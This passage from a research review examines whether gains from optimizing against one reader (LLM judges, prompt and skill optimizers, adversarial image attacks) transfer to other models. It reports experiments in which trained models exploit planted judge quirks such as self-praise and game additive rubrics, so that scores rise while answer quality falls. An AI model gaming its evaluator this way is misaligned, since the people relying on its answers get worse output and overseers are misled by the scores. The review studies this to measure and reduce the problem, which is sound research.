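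This setup is a working version of the earlier model, in which the training reader's score is information plus a private quirk. The score without the bonus, called the clean score, serves as the held-out reader. If the clean score had risen by 0.1 and every answer had acquired the feature, the training score would have risen by 0.6, and the transferable share would be 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

Wang and colleagues tried each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They marked the start of exploitation as the step when both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers had passed set thresholds.

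| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Exploitation begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good answers and in the rest, before any exploitation began. A value above 1 means good answers had the feature more often. Within each dataset, the model exploited a feature sooner if it was associated with good answers. Training that rewards good answers also makes such a feature more common, which gives the model more chances to discover the bonus. This pattern is plausible but not established, because there were only six runs.

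Exploitation also began earlier when the bonus was larger. For certain words on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. The three-part format spread gradually, so the estimated start of its exploitation ranges from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds.

If the transferable share is checked only once, the result depends on when. A test at step 400 would have found no exploitation of self-praise on either dataset, although it began fewer than 100 steps later. The model started using friendly closings so early that there was hardly any initial stage of purely useful improvement.

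After exploitation began, the clean score levelled off or fell. Training without a planted quirk raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for certain words it rose to 44.4, and with one for friendly closings to 43.2, but with one for self-praise it fell to 36.1. On a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7, while the three models trained on VerInstruct with exploited quirks scored between 23.7 and 27.3. So four of the six models trained with exploited quirks ended up worse than before training, which is more damage than a harmless private quirk would cause in the simple theory.

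A bonus worth half the full scale is much cruder than most natural biases. The experiment is good evidence that one quirk can change the shape of the curve, but with ordinary judges the change may come at different steps.

### When the rubric itself is the problem

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the untrained medical model with the one trained by the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

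On a 1-to-7 scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long.

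The wording of the comparison may have added to the reversal, since it instructed judges to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The preference was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Still, the transferable share for the same held-out reader can be high on a checklist and negative on overall quality.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the problem to adding up the criteria one by one. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical rubrics, with Doubao-mini as the training judge. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded the answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set had detailed criteria for each question, similar to the training rubrics. The other had criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

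Training raised the score on the detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut the score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question.

In a second set of three runs, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300, so more than 60% of the loss came in the first sixth of training. This shows that even early optimization can lower a text's score with other readers. The first 50 steps helped in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, but the outside test there mostly rewarded the same kind of content as the training rubrics.

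To see why the decline might come so fast, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from rewording an answer. The model could therefore gain far more by mentioning extra items than it lost by leaving out the most important recommendation.

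The alternative is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria. Under an ordinary sum, meeting one more criterion always earns a quarter of the group's weight. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it earns on average an eighth of the weight if the answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the other three, and 73% if those chances are 90%. Compared with the sum, this rule gives less reward for an isolated fact and more for completing a nearly finished group.

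| Training reward | Detailed criteria | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary sum, length limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Ordinary sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

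Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The researchers' full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It did slightly better than grouping alone, but so did asking the training judge for a single overall score. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The strong KL penalty protected the physicians' score mostly by keeping the model from changing much.

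None of these rewards brought the score on the physicians' criteria back to where it started. The effect also depended on the subject. Training with the ordinary sum lowered scores on a common set of criteria for focus and relevance by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. The researchers don't know why the writing scores rose.

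### What a better judge changes

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a better training judge kept more of the late gain and reduced the harm the rubric caused, but it couldn't supply what the rubric left out. In medicine, the overall rating given without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

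The choice of reference judge also affects these conclusions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the answers were also graded by Doubao-lite, a model from the training judge's family. Ordinary training raised scores on the detailed criteria by 17.7 points under Doubao-lite and 5.5 under DeepSeek. If Doubao-lite stands in for the training judge, about 0.31 of the gain carried over to DeepSeek. With the rewritten groups, the gains were 17.2 and 8.4, a share of 0.49. On the physicians' criteria, scores fell by 8.2 points under Doubao-lite and 28.1 under DeepSeek, so a held-out judge from the training judge's family would have made the training look much safer.

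The reference judges in all these studies are language models, and a stronger model doesn't necessarily judge more like people do. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the strong training judge agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15–28% of its new credit that the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved.

Reference judges can disagree about whether training made the answers better or worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two of them compared science answers without a rubric. DeepSeek preferred the trained model in about 99% of the pairs on which it reached a consistent decision, while GPT-5.6-luna, given the same pairs, preferred the untrained model in about 90%. DeepSeek seems to have given more weight to the trained model's completeness than to its extra length. For this training run, the share of the gain that carries over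 would be positive with one held-out judge and negative with the other.

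## Do prompts and agent skills tuned on one model help other models?

A model given a prompt or a set of instructions has to act on it, unlike a judge. Several research groups have tested whether finished prompts and instructions also help models that were not used in the search.

### How GEPA improves a prompt

GEPA, one of the six optimizers in the chess study, alternates between testing prompts and rewriting them:

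1. It starts a pool with the original prompt and scores that prompt on every task in a validation set.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool. Only prompts with the best score on at least one task are eligible, and GEPA favours those that are best on many.
3. The training reader attempts a few tasks with that prompt (three at a time in the chess study), and a program writes comments on its mistakes.
4. Another language model reads the prompt, the attempts and the comments, and rewrites the prompt.
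5. The training reader tries the same few tasks with the new prompt. If it does better, GEPA scores the new prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

In the chess study, Lesort and colleagues limited each GEPA run to about 3,400 scored answers. When the training reader picked a legal but wrong move, the rewriter received a reminder to look again at forcing checks, captures and threats.

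A prompt optimized with GEPA can pick up peculiarities of the training reader in two ways. The rewriter sees only that reader's mistakes, so it writes advice against them and leaves out advice that the reader doesn't need. GEPA also keeps any rewrite that improves that reader's performance, whatever the reason.

### What an agent skill contains

An agent skill is usually longer than a prompt and more like a short manual. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents the optimizer that SkillAdam was compared with. The training reader attempts about 40 tasks, and a rewriter, usually GPT-5.5, reviews the successes and failures in groups of eight and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. SkillOpt applies at most four of these edits at a time and keeps the new version only if the validation score rises.

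Most proposals fail this test. The six skills that Yang and colleagues made for GPT-5.5 each had one to four accepted updates and ended up 379 to 1,995 tokens long. A single accepted update raised the score on a theorem benchmark by 29 points over having no skill.

Most of the rules would make sense to a person. For household tasks, the skill recommends tracking which places have been searched and returning to the destination only once the agent is holding the object. For spreadsheets, it recommends checking the workbook's structure first, then writing computed values into the cells, even when the request mentions formulas.

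The spreadsheet rule suits the scoring program, which reads the values in the cells. Any model that follows the rule will probably score higher, but a person who asked for a formula might be worse off. This shared quirk comes from the scoring program, not the models, so a gain that carries over to every model may still be useless to a human reader.

The rewriter's own ability also matters. On two benchmarks, Yang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 as the rewriter with the same small model that served as the training reader. The small models achieved between 56% and 74% of GPT-5.5's gain. Some of the difference may come from knowledge that the small models lacked, which could help other readers too.

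### Prompts moved between models

The chess study tested seven prompts on seven other models each. Of these 49 pairings, 31 improved and 16 got worse. If improvement and decline were equally likely, 31 or more of the 47 that changed would improve about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that, though, because each prompt appears in seven pairings, so the pairings are not independent.

Jev's prompt improved all seven other models, but the smallest gain, 0.18 points, is only one extra puzzle out of 559. The largest was on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from 14.5% to 17.6%, or about 17 more puzzles. Prompts tuned for DeepSeek with the optimizer that worked best on it raised its score by only 1.8 points on average, considerably less than Jev's prompt did.

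The transferable share in this case is probably above one, since Jev's best optimizer raised Jev's own score by an average of 2.0 points, compared with DeepSeek's 3.1. The grid tends to make shares look too low, because Lesort and colleagues chose each model's prompt by its score on the same test puzzles, which favours prompts that happened to suit the training reader. Differences of a point or less could easily reverse with new puzzles.

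Flash Lite's prompt, which made five of the seven other models worse, consisted mostly of worked examples. Such examples help some models and hurt others. BootstrapFewShot, an optimizer that only adds worked examples, raised Flash Lite's score by 6.1 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's by 8.5 and Muse Spark's by 3.0, even though it chose the examples separately for each model.

Muse Spark produces thousands of tokens for each move and Luna well over a thousand, while Flash Lite produces about 14. The examples show a position followed directly by a move, which may discourage a model from reasoning first. This can't be the whole explanation, because two other models that answer immediately, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o Mini, also did slightly worse with examples.

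In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found less transfer. They ran GEPA separately for 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, with 20 steps of 20 questions each. The task, from the ANLI dataset, was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. They then tested each model's prompt on the other ten with 400 questions. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average, or about six of the 400 questions.

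With the borrowed prompts, the receiving models gave the same answer as with their original prompt on an average of 90.4% of the questions. One possible reason for the poor transfer is that these models already understood the task, so the search could add little general information. It could add more to chess advice or spreadsheet procedures.

Chlenski and colleagues also measured how far a new prompt shifted each model's preference for one answer over another on individual questions, in log-odds. One model's shifts explained only 4% to 9% of the variation in another model's shifts. Measurement noise could partly explain this low figure. But if the same prompt pushes two models in different directions on most questions, an average gain for one is weak evidence that the other will gain.

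A borrowed prompt also seems to shift the receiving model toward the source model's original answers. For each question, Chlenski and colleagues took the difference between the two models' original log-odds (source minus receiver) and correlated it with the change in the receiver's log-odds when it was given the borrowed prompt. The average correlation was 0.71 for Qwen-14B, the most easily influenced model.

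But $R$ appears in both differences. If $D$, $R$ and $R'$ were completely independent and equally variable, the correlation would still be

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}} = 0.5.$$

A prompt that only made Qwen-14B less confident would also produce a positive correlation, so the result is weak evidence that prompts transmit the preferences of the model they were tuned on.

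### Gaps measured from the best prompt

*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's score with a borrowed prompt to its score with the best prompt found for it, using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.7% with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.5% with its own. GPT-5 scored 97.0% with Llama's best prompt and 99.4% with its own, a difference of four problems.

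The 10.8-point gap for Llama is large, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5's prompt hurt Llama or how much of the gain carried over, because both depend on Llama's score with a plain starting prompt. If that score was 60%, most of Llama's possible gain would have carried over, but if it was 75%, the borrowed prompt would have made Llama worse.

A gap of this kind also appears almost by definition. If a search finds the best possible prompt for a model, no prompt tuned on another model can beat it, and most will do worse. DeepSeek's result with Jev's chess prompt was possible only because the searches on DeepSeek had not found the best prompt.

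### Skills moved between models

*SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest grid of skill transfers between models. Its system compares a model's failed attempts with its successful attempts at similar tasks and writes a skill from the differences. It then runs the same tasks with and without the skill and counts the failures the skill fixes and the successes it breaks. If a skill fixes 10 answers out of 100 and breaks 4, its net effect is 6 points. The system revises the skill over several rounds and keeps the best version, unless its net effect is too small.

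Ma and colleagues tested the skills from each of six models on the other five, using four benchmarks with 100 tasks each, for a total of 120 transfers. In 70% of them, the receiving model did at least as well as with no skill, and in 42% it improved by more than 5 points.

The 70% figure makes transfer look safer than it is, because the grid includes cases where the system had rejected a model's skill. These were recorded as transfers with no skill, which count as "at least as well". The 42% figure is more informative. If a useless skill changed the outcome of about a quarter of the 100 tasks at random, the standard error would be 5 points, so only about 16% of useless skills would appear to help by more than 5 points. Many of the skills therefore probably did help other models.

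The strongest models didn't produce the most transferable skills. On average, skills from the small model Qwen-2.5-7B helped other models most on ALFWorld, the household tasks, and skills from GPT-5.4-nano helped them most on ScienceWorld, a game of simulated science experiments.

Two other studies report enough scores to calculate the share of the gain that carries over in individual transfers. Yang and colleagues tuned skills on GPT-5.4 and gave them to its smaller versions, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. In *GraphSkillEvo*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, tuning skills on GPT-5.4-nano and giving them to GPT-5.4. They tested SkillOpt and their own optimizer, which keeps a pool of four skills organized as workflows, revises them and combines parts from different skills.

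The table gives both gains in percentage points. The scaled share, as before, compares a borrowed text with one tuned for the same reader.

| Optimizer | Training reader → held-out reader | Benchmark | Training reader's gain | Held-out reader's gain | Share | Scaled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | GPT-5.4 → mini | Spreadsheets | 21.1 | 9.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| SkillOpt | GPT-5.4 → nano | Spreadsheets | 21.1 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
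| SkillOpt | GPT-5.4 → mini | Theorems | 7.2 | 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| SkillOpt | GPT-5.4 → nano | Theorems | 7.2 | 5.6 | 0.78 | 1.40 |
| SkillOpt | nano → GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 11.4 | 6.4 | 0.56 | 1.36 |
| SkillOpt | nano → GPT-5.4 | Spreadsheets | 15.0 | 14.1 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| SkillOpt | nano → GPT-5.4 | Document images | 41.1 | 10.3 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| GraphSkillEvo | nano → GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 14.8 | 6.6 | 0.44 | 1.04 |
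| GraphSkillEvo | nano → GPT-5.4 | Spreadsheets | 25.6 | 32.6 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| GraphSkillEvo | nano → GPT-5.4 | Document images | 44.2 | 10.8 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

All ten held-out gains are positive, but the shares range from 0.14 to 1.27. SkillAdam's shares, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4-mini, varied about as widely.

Low shares have different causes in different rows. On document images, GPT-5.4 gained only about a quarter as much as nano because it started at 79% and nano at 37%. It did nearly as well with nano's skills as with its own, so nearly all the gain available to it carried over.

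On spreadsheets, nano gained 3.0 points from GPT-5.4's skill but 19.0 from its own, so it had plenty of room to improve. GPT-5.4's skill may have lacked information that nano needed, because a search that corrects only a strong model's mistakes can leave out steps that model already gets right. Missing information would make the share low even if the skill contained no quirks.

This would also explain why skills seem to transfer better from weak models to strong ones than the reverse, since a strong model can skip advice it doesn't need. Lesort and colleagues point out that earlier studies of prompts found the same asymmetry.

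However, the two skill studies can't establish this. Without a skill, Nano scored 23.5% on spreadsheets in Yang and colleagues' tests and 35.1% in Sun and colleagues', so the test conditions differed. Yang and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 as the main rewriter, while Sun and colleagues used the training reader itself.

Some of the ratios also rest on very few tasks. Judging from Nano's scores, the theorem benchmark has about 125 questions. Nano answered five more of them correctly with its own skill and seven more with GPT-5.4's skill, so the scaled share of 1.40 comes from a difference of two questions.

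As with SkillAdam, part of these gains can come from the first draft, and how much varies. In one of Yang and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, nano scored 49.3% with the first draft and 74.6% with the final version. It had scored 34.3% with no skill in the main tests, so more than a third of the gain may have come from the draft. In a spreadsheet run with GPT-5.5, the score was 40.4% with the first draft, slightly below the 41.8% with no skill, so the entire gain came from the search.

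The models in the table all belong to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, so they may share quirks that a Llama model or a person doesn't have. The chess, ANLI and SKILLGEN grids include models from several companies, and the results there are more mixed.

### How a share can exceed one

With GraphSkillEvo, GPT-5.4 gained more from nano's spreadsheet skill than nano did. This can happen without any measurement error, because a text may remove an obstacle that both models face, and the stronger model can then complete more of the tasks that the obstacle had blocked.

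Suppose both models fail the same 40 of 100 spreadsheet tasks because they write formulas where the scoring program expects values, and a rule in the skill fixes this. Apart from this error, the stronger model would have done 32 of those tasks correctly and the weaker model 24, so the rule raises their scores by 32 and 24 points. The share is then 32/24, or 1.33, although both models understood the rule equally well.

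The share can exceed one even when part of the gain is specific to the model the skill was tuned on. Suppose an odd phrase in the skill gives the weaker model another 4 points but does nothing for the stronger one. The share is then 32/28, or 1.14. Only a comparison with a paraphrase or another control would reveal the phrase's effect.

Both gains from Jev's chess prompt were only 2 or 3 points, so they are more likely to be due to chance than the spreadsheet skill's gains of 25.6 and 32.6 points.

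### The same model in different software

An agent is a model plus the software around it, often called a *harness*, which lets the model open files, run programs and see the results. Yang and colleagues tuned skills for GPT-5.5 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then used them with the same model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also did the reverse.

| Tuned in → used in | Benchmark | Gain where tuned | Gain where used | Share |
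|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex → Claude Code | Spreadsheets | 57.5 | 59.7 | 1.04 |
| Claude Code → Codex | Spreadsheets | 58.3 | 43.6 | 0.75 |
| Codex → Claude Code | Theorems | 43.2 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| Claude Code → Codex | Theorems | 15.7 | 12.8 | 0.82 |

On spreadsheets, most or all of the gain carried over. On the theorem questions, a skill that added 43 points in Codex added less than 2 in Claude Code, although the model was the same. GPT-5.5 could have gained more in Claude Code, since a skill tuned there raised its score by 15.7 points.

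The share of 0.82 in the last row also makes the skill look more transferable than it was. The borrowed skill gained 12.8 points in Codex, while a skill tuned in Codex gained 43.2, so the borrowed skill's scaled share is only 0.30. The unscaled share is high mainly because the skill hadn't gained much in Claude Code either.

A text can therefore fit a particular combination of model and software. If a company replaces both at once and performance drops, that doesn't show that the new model reads the text differently.

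### Why finished texts don't form a curve

Sorting these results by the size of the training reader's gain does not necessarily produce a transfer curve, even though the chess study appears to show transfer getting worse as optimization increases. Flash Lite had the largest gain and one of the least transferable prompts, while Jev had a smaller gain and a prompt that helped every reader.

But a large gain doesn't necessarily mean more optimization, since Flash Lite may have been easier to improve. The optimizers also differed in what they could write and how long they searched. SIMBA, which produced the best prompts for Flash Lite, tried six candidates at each of eight steps, while COPRO wrote ten variants in each of three rounds. Lesort and colleagues used each optimizer's recommended settings rather than equal budgets.

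The two optimizers that Sun and colleagues ran on nano show how such a comparison can mislead. On spreadsheets, SkillOpt raised nano's score by 15.0 points with a share of 0.94, and GraphSkillEvo raised it by 25.6 points with a share of 1.27. The share rises with optimization if optimization is measured by the gain, but falls if it is measured by tokens, since SkillOpt's search used 25.2 million tokens and GraphSkillEvo's only 9.2 million. These conclusions conflict because the two optimizers differ in method as well as in how much they searched.

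The other transfer tests, like the chess grid, cover only the start and end of each search, so they can't show when a text stopped suiting other models.

### What happens during a search

Several studies follow a search as it runs, but they mostly test the training reader. *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompt optimizers on TREC, a task in which a model sorts questions by the type of answer they need. It plotted the accuracy of the training reader, DeepSeek-V3, on new questions against the number of prompts generated, up to about 300.

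Optimizers that rewrite prompts after analysing mistakes achieved most of their improvement in the first two or three steps. Shi and colleagues attribute the plateau to rewrites that add details about individual training questions. Their plot shows only the best prompt found up to each step, so later rewrites that did worse would not appear in it.

Shi and colleagues' optimizer, GRACE, shows the rewriter both successes and failures and rejects any rewrite that doesn't improve the validation score. After five rejections in a row, it shortens the prompt and replaces specific details with general advice. On TREC, accuracy was 66.2% with the starting prompt, 90.6% with the best rival's, and 94.2% with GRACE's. Shi and colleagues also report that GRACE's prompts transferred better to other models. This suggests that removing details may help with new readers as well as new questions, but the comparison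 used finished prompts, so it can't show when the details began to hurt.

*TextReg* shows the same accumulation of detail with a worse outcome. The prompt grew from 41 to 351 tokens, and accuracy on other kinds of tasks fell below its starting level. This is overfitting to the task and isn't evidence that the prompt relies on a quirk specific to one model.

Yang and colleagues found no such decline on new tasks of the same kind. After each pass through the training tasks, they tested GPT-5.5's skills on spreadsheets, trivia and theorems, and the test scores followed the validation scores. This is probably partly because SkillOpt discards any version that doesn't raise the validation score.

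Without such a rule, later versions can be much worse than earlier ones. Ma and colleagues scored the skill after each round of revision. By the eighth round, the latest version was on average 3.1 points worse than no skill, while the best version so far was 8.1 points better. Both figures come from the tasks used to choose the best version, so the 8.1 points include some luck. The best-so-far score also can't fall when later versions are worse.

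These results concern different questions:

| Study | What the researchers followed | Tasks | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Best prompt found so far | New questions of the same kind | Training reader |
| Yang and colleagues | Skill after each pass through the training tasks | New tasks of the same kind | Training reader |
| Ma and colleagues | Latest and best skill after each round | Tasks used for selection | Training reader |
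| Sun and colleagues | Validation score as the search used more tokens | Tasks used for selection | Training reader |

None of these four curves includes tests of a second model at successive points, so none measures how the transferable share changes. Tests on new tasks don't measure this either. Lesort and colleagues also had the optimized models play short games against the chess engine Stockfish, and the puzzle gains didn't clearly carry over. Flash Lite's average loss per move went from 56.0 to 52.7 hundredths of a pawn, a difference well within the variation between runs. Flash Lite was using the prompt made for it, so this was a failure to transfer to a new task rather than to a new reader.

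Validation rules have the same limitation. They reject rewrites that help the training reader on only a few tasks, but they accept a phrase that improves its answers on every task, even if the phrase has no effect on other models.

Together, the four studies suggest that longer searches soon stop helping even the model the text was tuned on, and that optimizers avoid losses mainly by discarding later versions. If the text stops changing, the share of its gain that carries over to other models stops changing too. Most of the loss in transfer in these searches may therefore come from the first few accepted rewrites, with little further decline however long the search continues. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check. Yang and colleagues' GPT-5.5 runs had at most four accepted updates per skill, so only five versions of each document, including the first draft, would need to be tested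 on a second model.

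## Does it matter what kinds of text the search is allowed to produce?

The optimizers in the previous section used a language model to write, so they produced mostly readable English. Other searches can string together tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) in any order, adjust the pixels of an image, or change the numbers that represent a word inside the model. This extra freedom usually increases the gain on the training reader, since the best of a larger set of candidates tends to be better. It can also lower the share of that gain that carries over to other readers, even when the number of steps stays the same.

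### One game with two vocabularies

In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) varied how freely a search could choose its text and kept almost everything else the same. In their game, a speaker network sees three images of colored shapes and produces up to ten tokens to identify one of them. A listener network sees the tokens and the images, and picks an image.

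The researchers trained listeners on correct captions until each picked the right image at least 92% of the time. Then they froze one listener and trained a speaker on 15,000 games to raise the probability this listener assigned to the right image. Listeners trained on other games served as held-out readers.

One speaker could use only the 15 tokens that occur in the captions, while the other could use the whole vocabulary of the language model GPT-2, about 51,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on new games, averaged over ten runs. Guessing would give 33%.

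| Vocabulary | Training listener | Held-out listener | Speaker's tokens that occur in captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| About 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

Using the large vocabulary instead of the small one raised the training listener's accuracy by 4 points and lowered the held-out listener's by 44. The transferable share fell from 0.82 to 0.04, assuming every listener would guess at random with an untrained speaker. Both speakers trained for the same number of steps, so training length can't explain the difference. Neither can overfitting to the training games, because the training listener also did well on new ones.

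Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to overconfidence. A listener that receives meaningless tokens should give each image a probability of about one third, but the single listener gave one image nearly all the probability. Most of the 51,000 tokens never appeared in its training, so its responses to them probably depended on its network's random initial values, which differ between listeners. The speaker's messages came to fit that one listener's accidental responses.

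Their evidence for overconfidence is partly circular because the meaningless messages in the test came from a speaker trained to make a single listener certain. The test therefore doesn't show how a listener would react to random tokens.

To fix the problem, the researchers trained the speaker on the average prediction of $n$ listeners:

$$\bar{p}(u) = \frac{p_1(u) + p_2(u) + \cdots + p_n(u)}{n},$$

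where $p_j(u)$ is the probability that listener $j$ gives to the right image after the message $u$. Suppose a code makes one of 30 listeners 99% sure and leaves the rest guessing. The average is then only 0.36, whereas a plain description that makes every listener 90% sure scores 0.90.

As Wang and colleagues increased the number of listeners from 1 to 30, the gap between training and held-out listeners closed. Even with 30 listeners, only 48% of the speaker's tokens came from the game's captions, so a message can work for new listeners without being good English. They also tried dropout, which imitates a group by randomly switching off parts of one listener. It didn't help, presumably because every version still came from the same network.

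### Embeddings that match no word

A language model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, before processing it. Prompt tuning adjusts those numbers directly, so the result need not match any word. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) optimized 4,800 embeddings to represent 40 visual concepts in three models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates images, OWL-v2 finds objects in images, and the third model classifies images.

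An embedding from one model doesn't work directly in another, so the researchers used more than 40,000 shared words to fit a linear map between each pair of models. When they passed ordinary words through the map, including words left out of the fitting, the receiving model performed almost as well as with its own embeddings. The optimized embeddings lost much of their performance when mapped the same way.

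Keeping the search close to a real word didn't remove this problem. Performance on the original model stopped improving once the search could move half the distance to the nearest other word. Within that distance, an altered "cat" could make Stable Diffusion draw a vase. The alterations were specific to the starting word and also depended on the model.

Some of the loss may come from the map, because the researchers fitted it to words and it may discard differences that never occur between words. Random small changes to a word's embedding did survive the map, but those changes contained no useful information. The study is good evidence that optimized embeddings are hard to move between models, but weaker evidence that the second model couldn't have used them with a better map.

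### Skills made of pixels

Images avoid the translation problem, since any model that accepts images can receive the same one. In *SKILL.PNG*, Seeth, Kempkes and colleagues (2026) turned agent skills into images. They started with a plain gray square and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to make a frozen model more likely to answer training questions correctly. The finished images look like colorful noise.

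The researchers compared these images with text skills from SkillOpt, the optimizer described in the previous section. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the gains over no skill were:

| Benchmark | Image skill | Text skill |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (trivia) | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| TRAJECT-Bench (choosing software tools) | −0.2 | 6.7 |
| LiveMathematicianBench (theorems) | 13.8 | −2.5 |
| T1 (travel planning) | 25.8 | 3.1 |

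Qwen's images changed three other models' scores by between −2.1 and 2.8 points. On travel planning, this puts the transferable share between −0.08 and 0.11. Images of random noise changed scores by similar amounts.

The text skill raised the trivia scores of all three other models, by 1.9 to 5.9 points. It didn't clearly help them on any other benchmark, including TRAJECT-Bench, where it had helped Qwen most. Text therefore transferred better than pixels, but the evidence comes from one benchmark. The two methods also differ in more than the freedom they give the search, because GPT-6 Luna proposed the text edits and could add knowledge that Qwen lacked.

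An image optimized for Qwen3.5-4B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B together worked for both. It raised Gemma's scores by 11.7 to 35.1 points on three benchmarks, but it didn't improve transfer to the two models outside the pair. Wang and colleagues had an easier case because they used up to 30 listeners, all with the same design and trained on the same kind of captions.

Seeth and colleagues also asked the models to describe the images. A model called its own image noise or corrupted in 0% to 24% of its answers, and it said the same of other models' images in 47% to 85%. Gemma described its trivia image as a fill-in-the-blank quiz and read travel-related words in its travel image. So an image can have something like content for one model and look like static to the rest. But most answers didn't connect the image with its task, and the researchers suspect that some of the gains come from picking up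 answer formats or patterns in the answer options.

Cutting the number of adjustable pixels to one sixteenth reduced Qwen's gain surprisingly little. The smaller image kept 86% of the gain on trivia and 76% on travel planning. The researchers didn't test the smaller images on other models, so their results don't show whether this restriction improves transfer.

### When more steps reduce transfer, and when they don't

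Researchers studied transfer between image classifiers long before anyone optimized agent skills. An *adversarial example* is an image altered so slightly that people don't notice, but a classifier gives the wrong answer. In this setting, the classifier under attack is the training reader, and other classifiers are held-out readers.

In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked 1,000 photographs that every network in the study classified correctly, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Success rates started at zero, so they are also gains. The table shows attacks on a network called Inception v3 and their average success on three other ordinary networks.

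| Attack | Inception v3 | Other networks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 26.6% | 0.37 |
| Ten steps | 100.0% | 19.6% | 0.20 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100.0% | 44.1% | 0.44 |

Going from one step to ten made the attack stronger against the training network but weaker against the others, a marginal share of about −0.25. The researchers also attacked three more networks, and in all 12 pairings of ordinary networks the share was lower with ten plain steps than with one. These are separate attacks with the same total limit on pixel changes, not checkpoints of one search, and attacks with more steps use smaller steps.

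The plain attack follows the direction that most increases the network's error at the current image. Momentum adds up the directions from earlier steps:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla J(x_t)}{\|\nabla J(x_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Here $J$ is the network's error, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mu$ sets how much of the past directions to keep. A direction that helps at only one point tends to cancel out, while one that keeps helping builds up. Dong and colleagues compare this with training a model, where methods that stabilize learning also improve results on new data.

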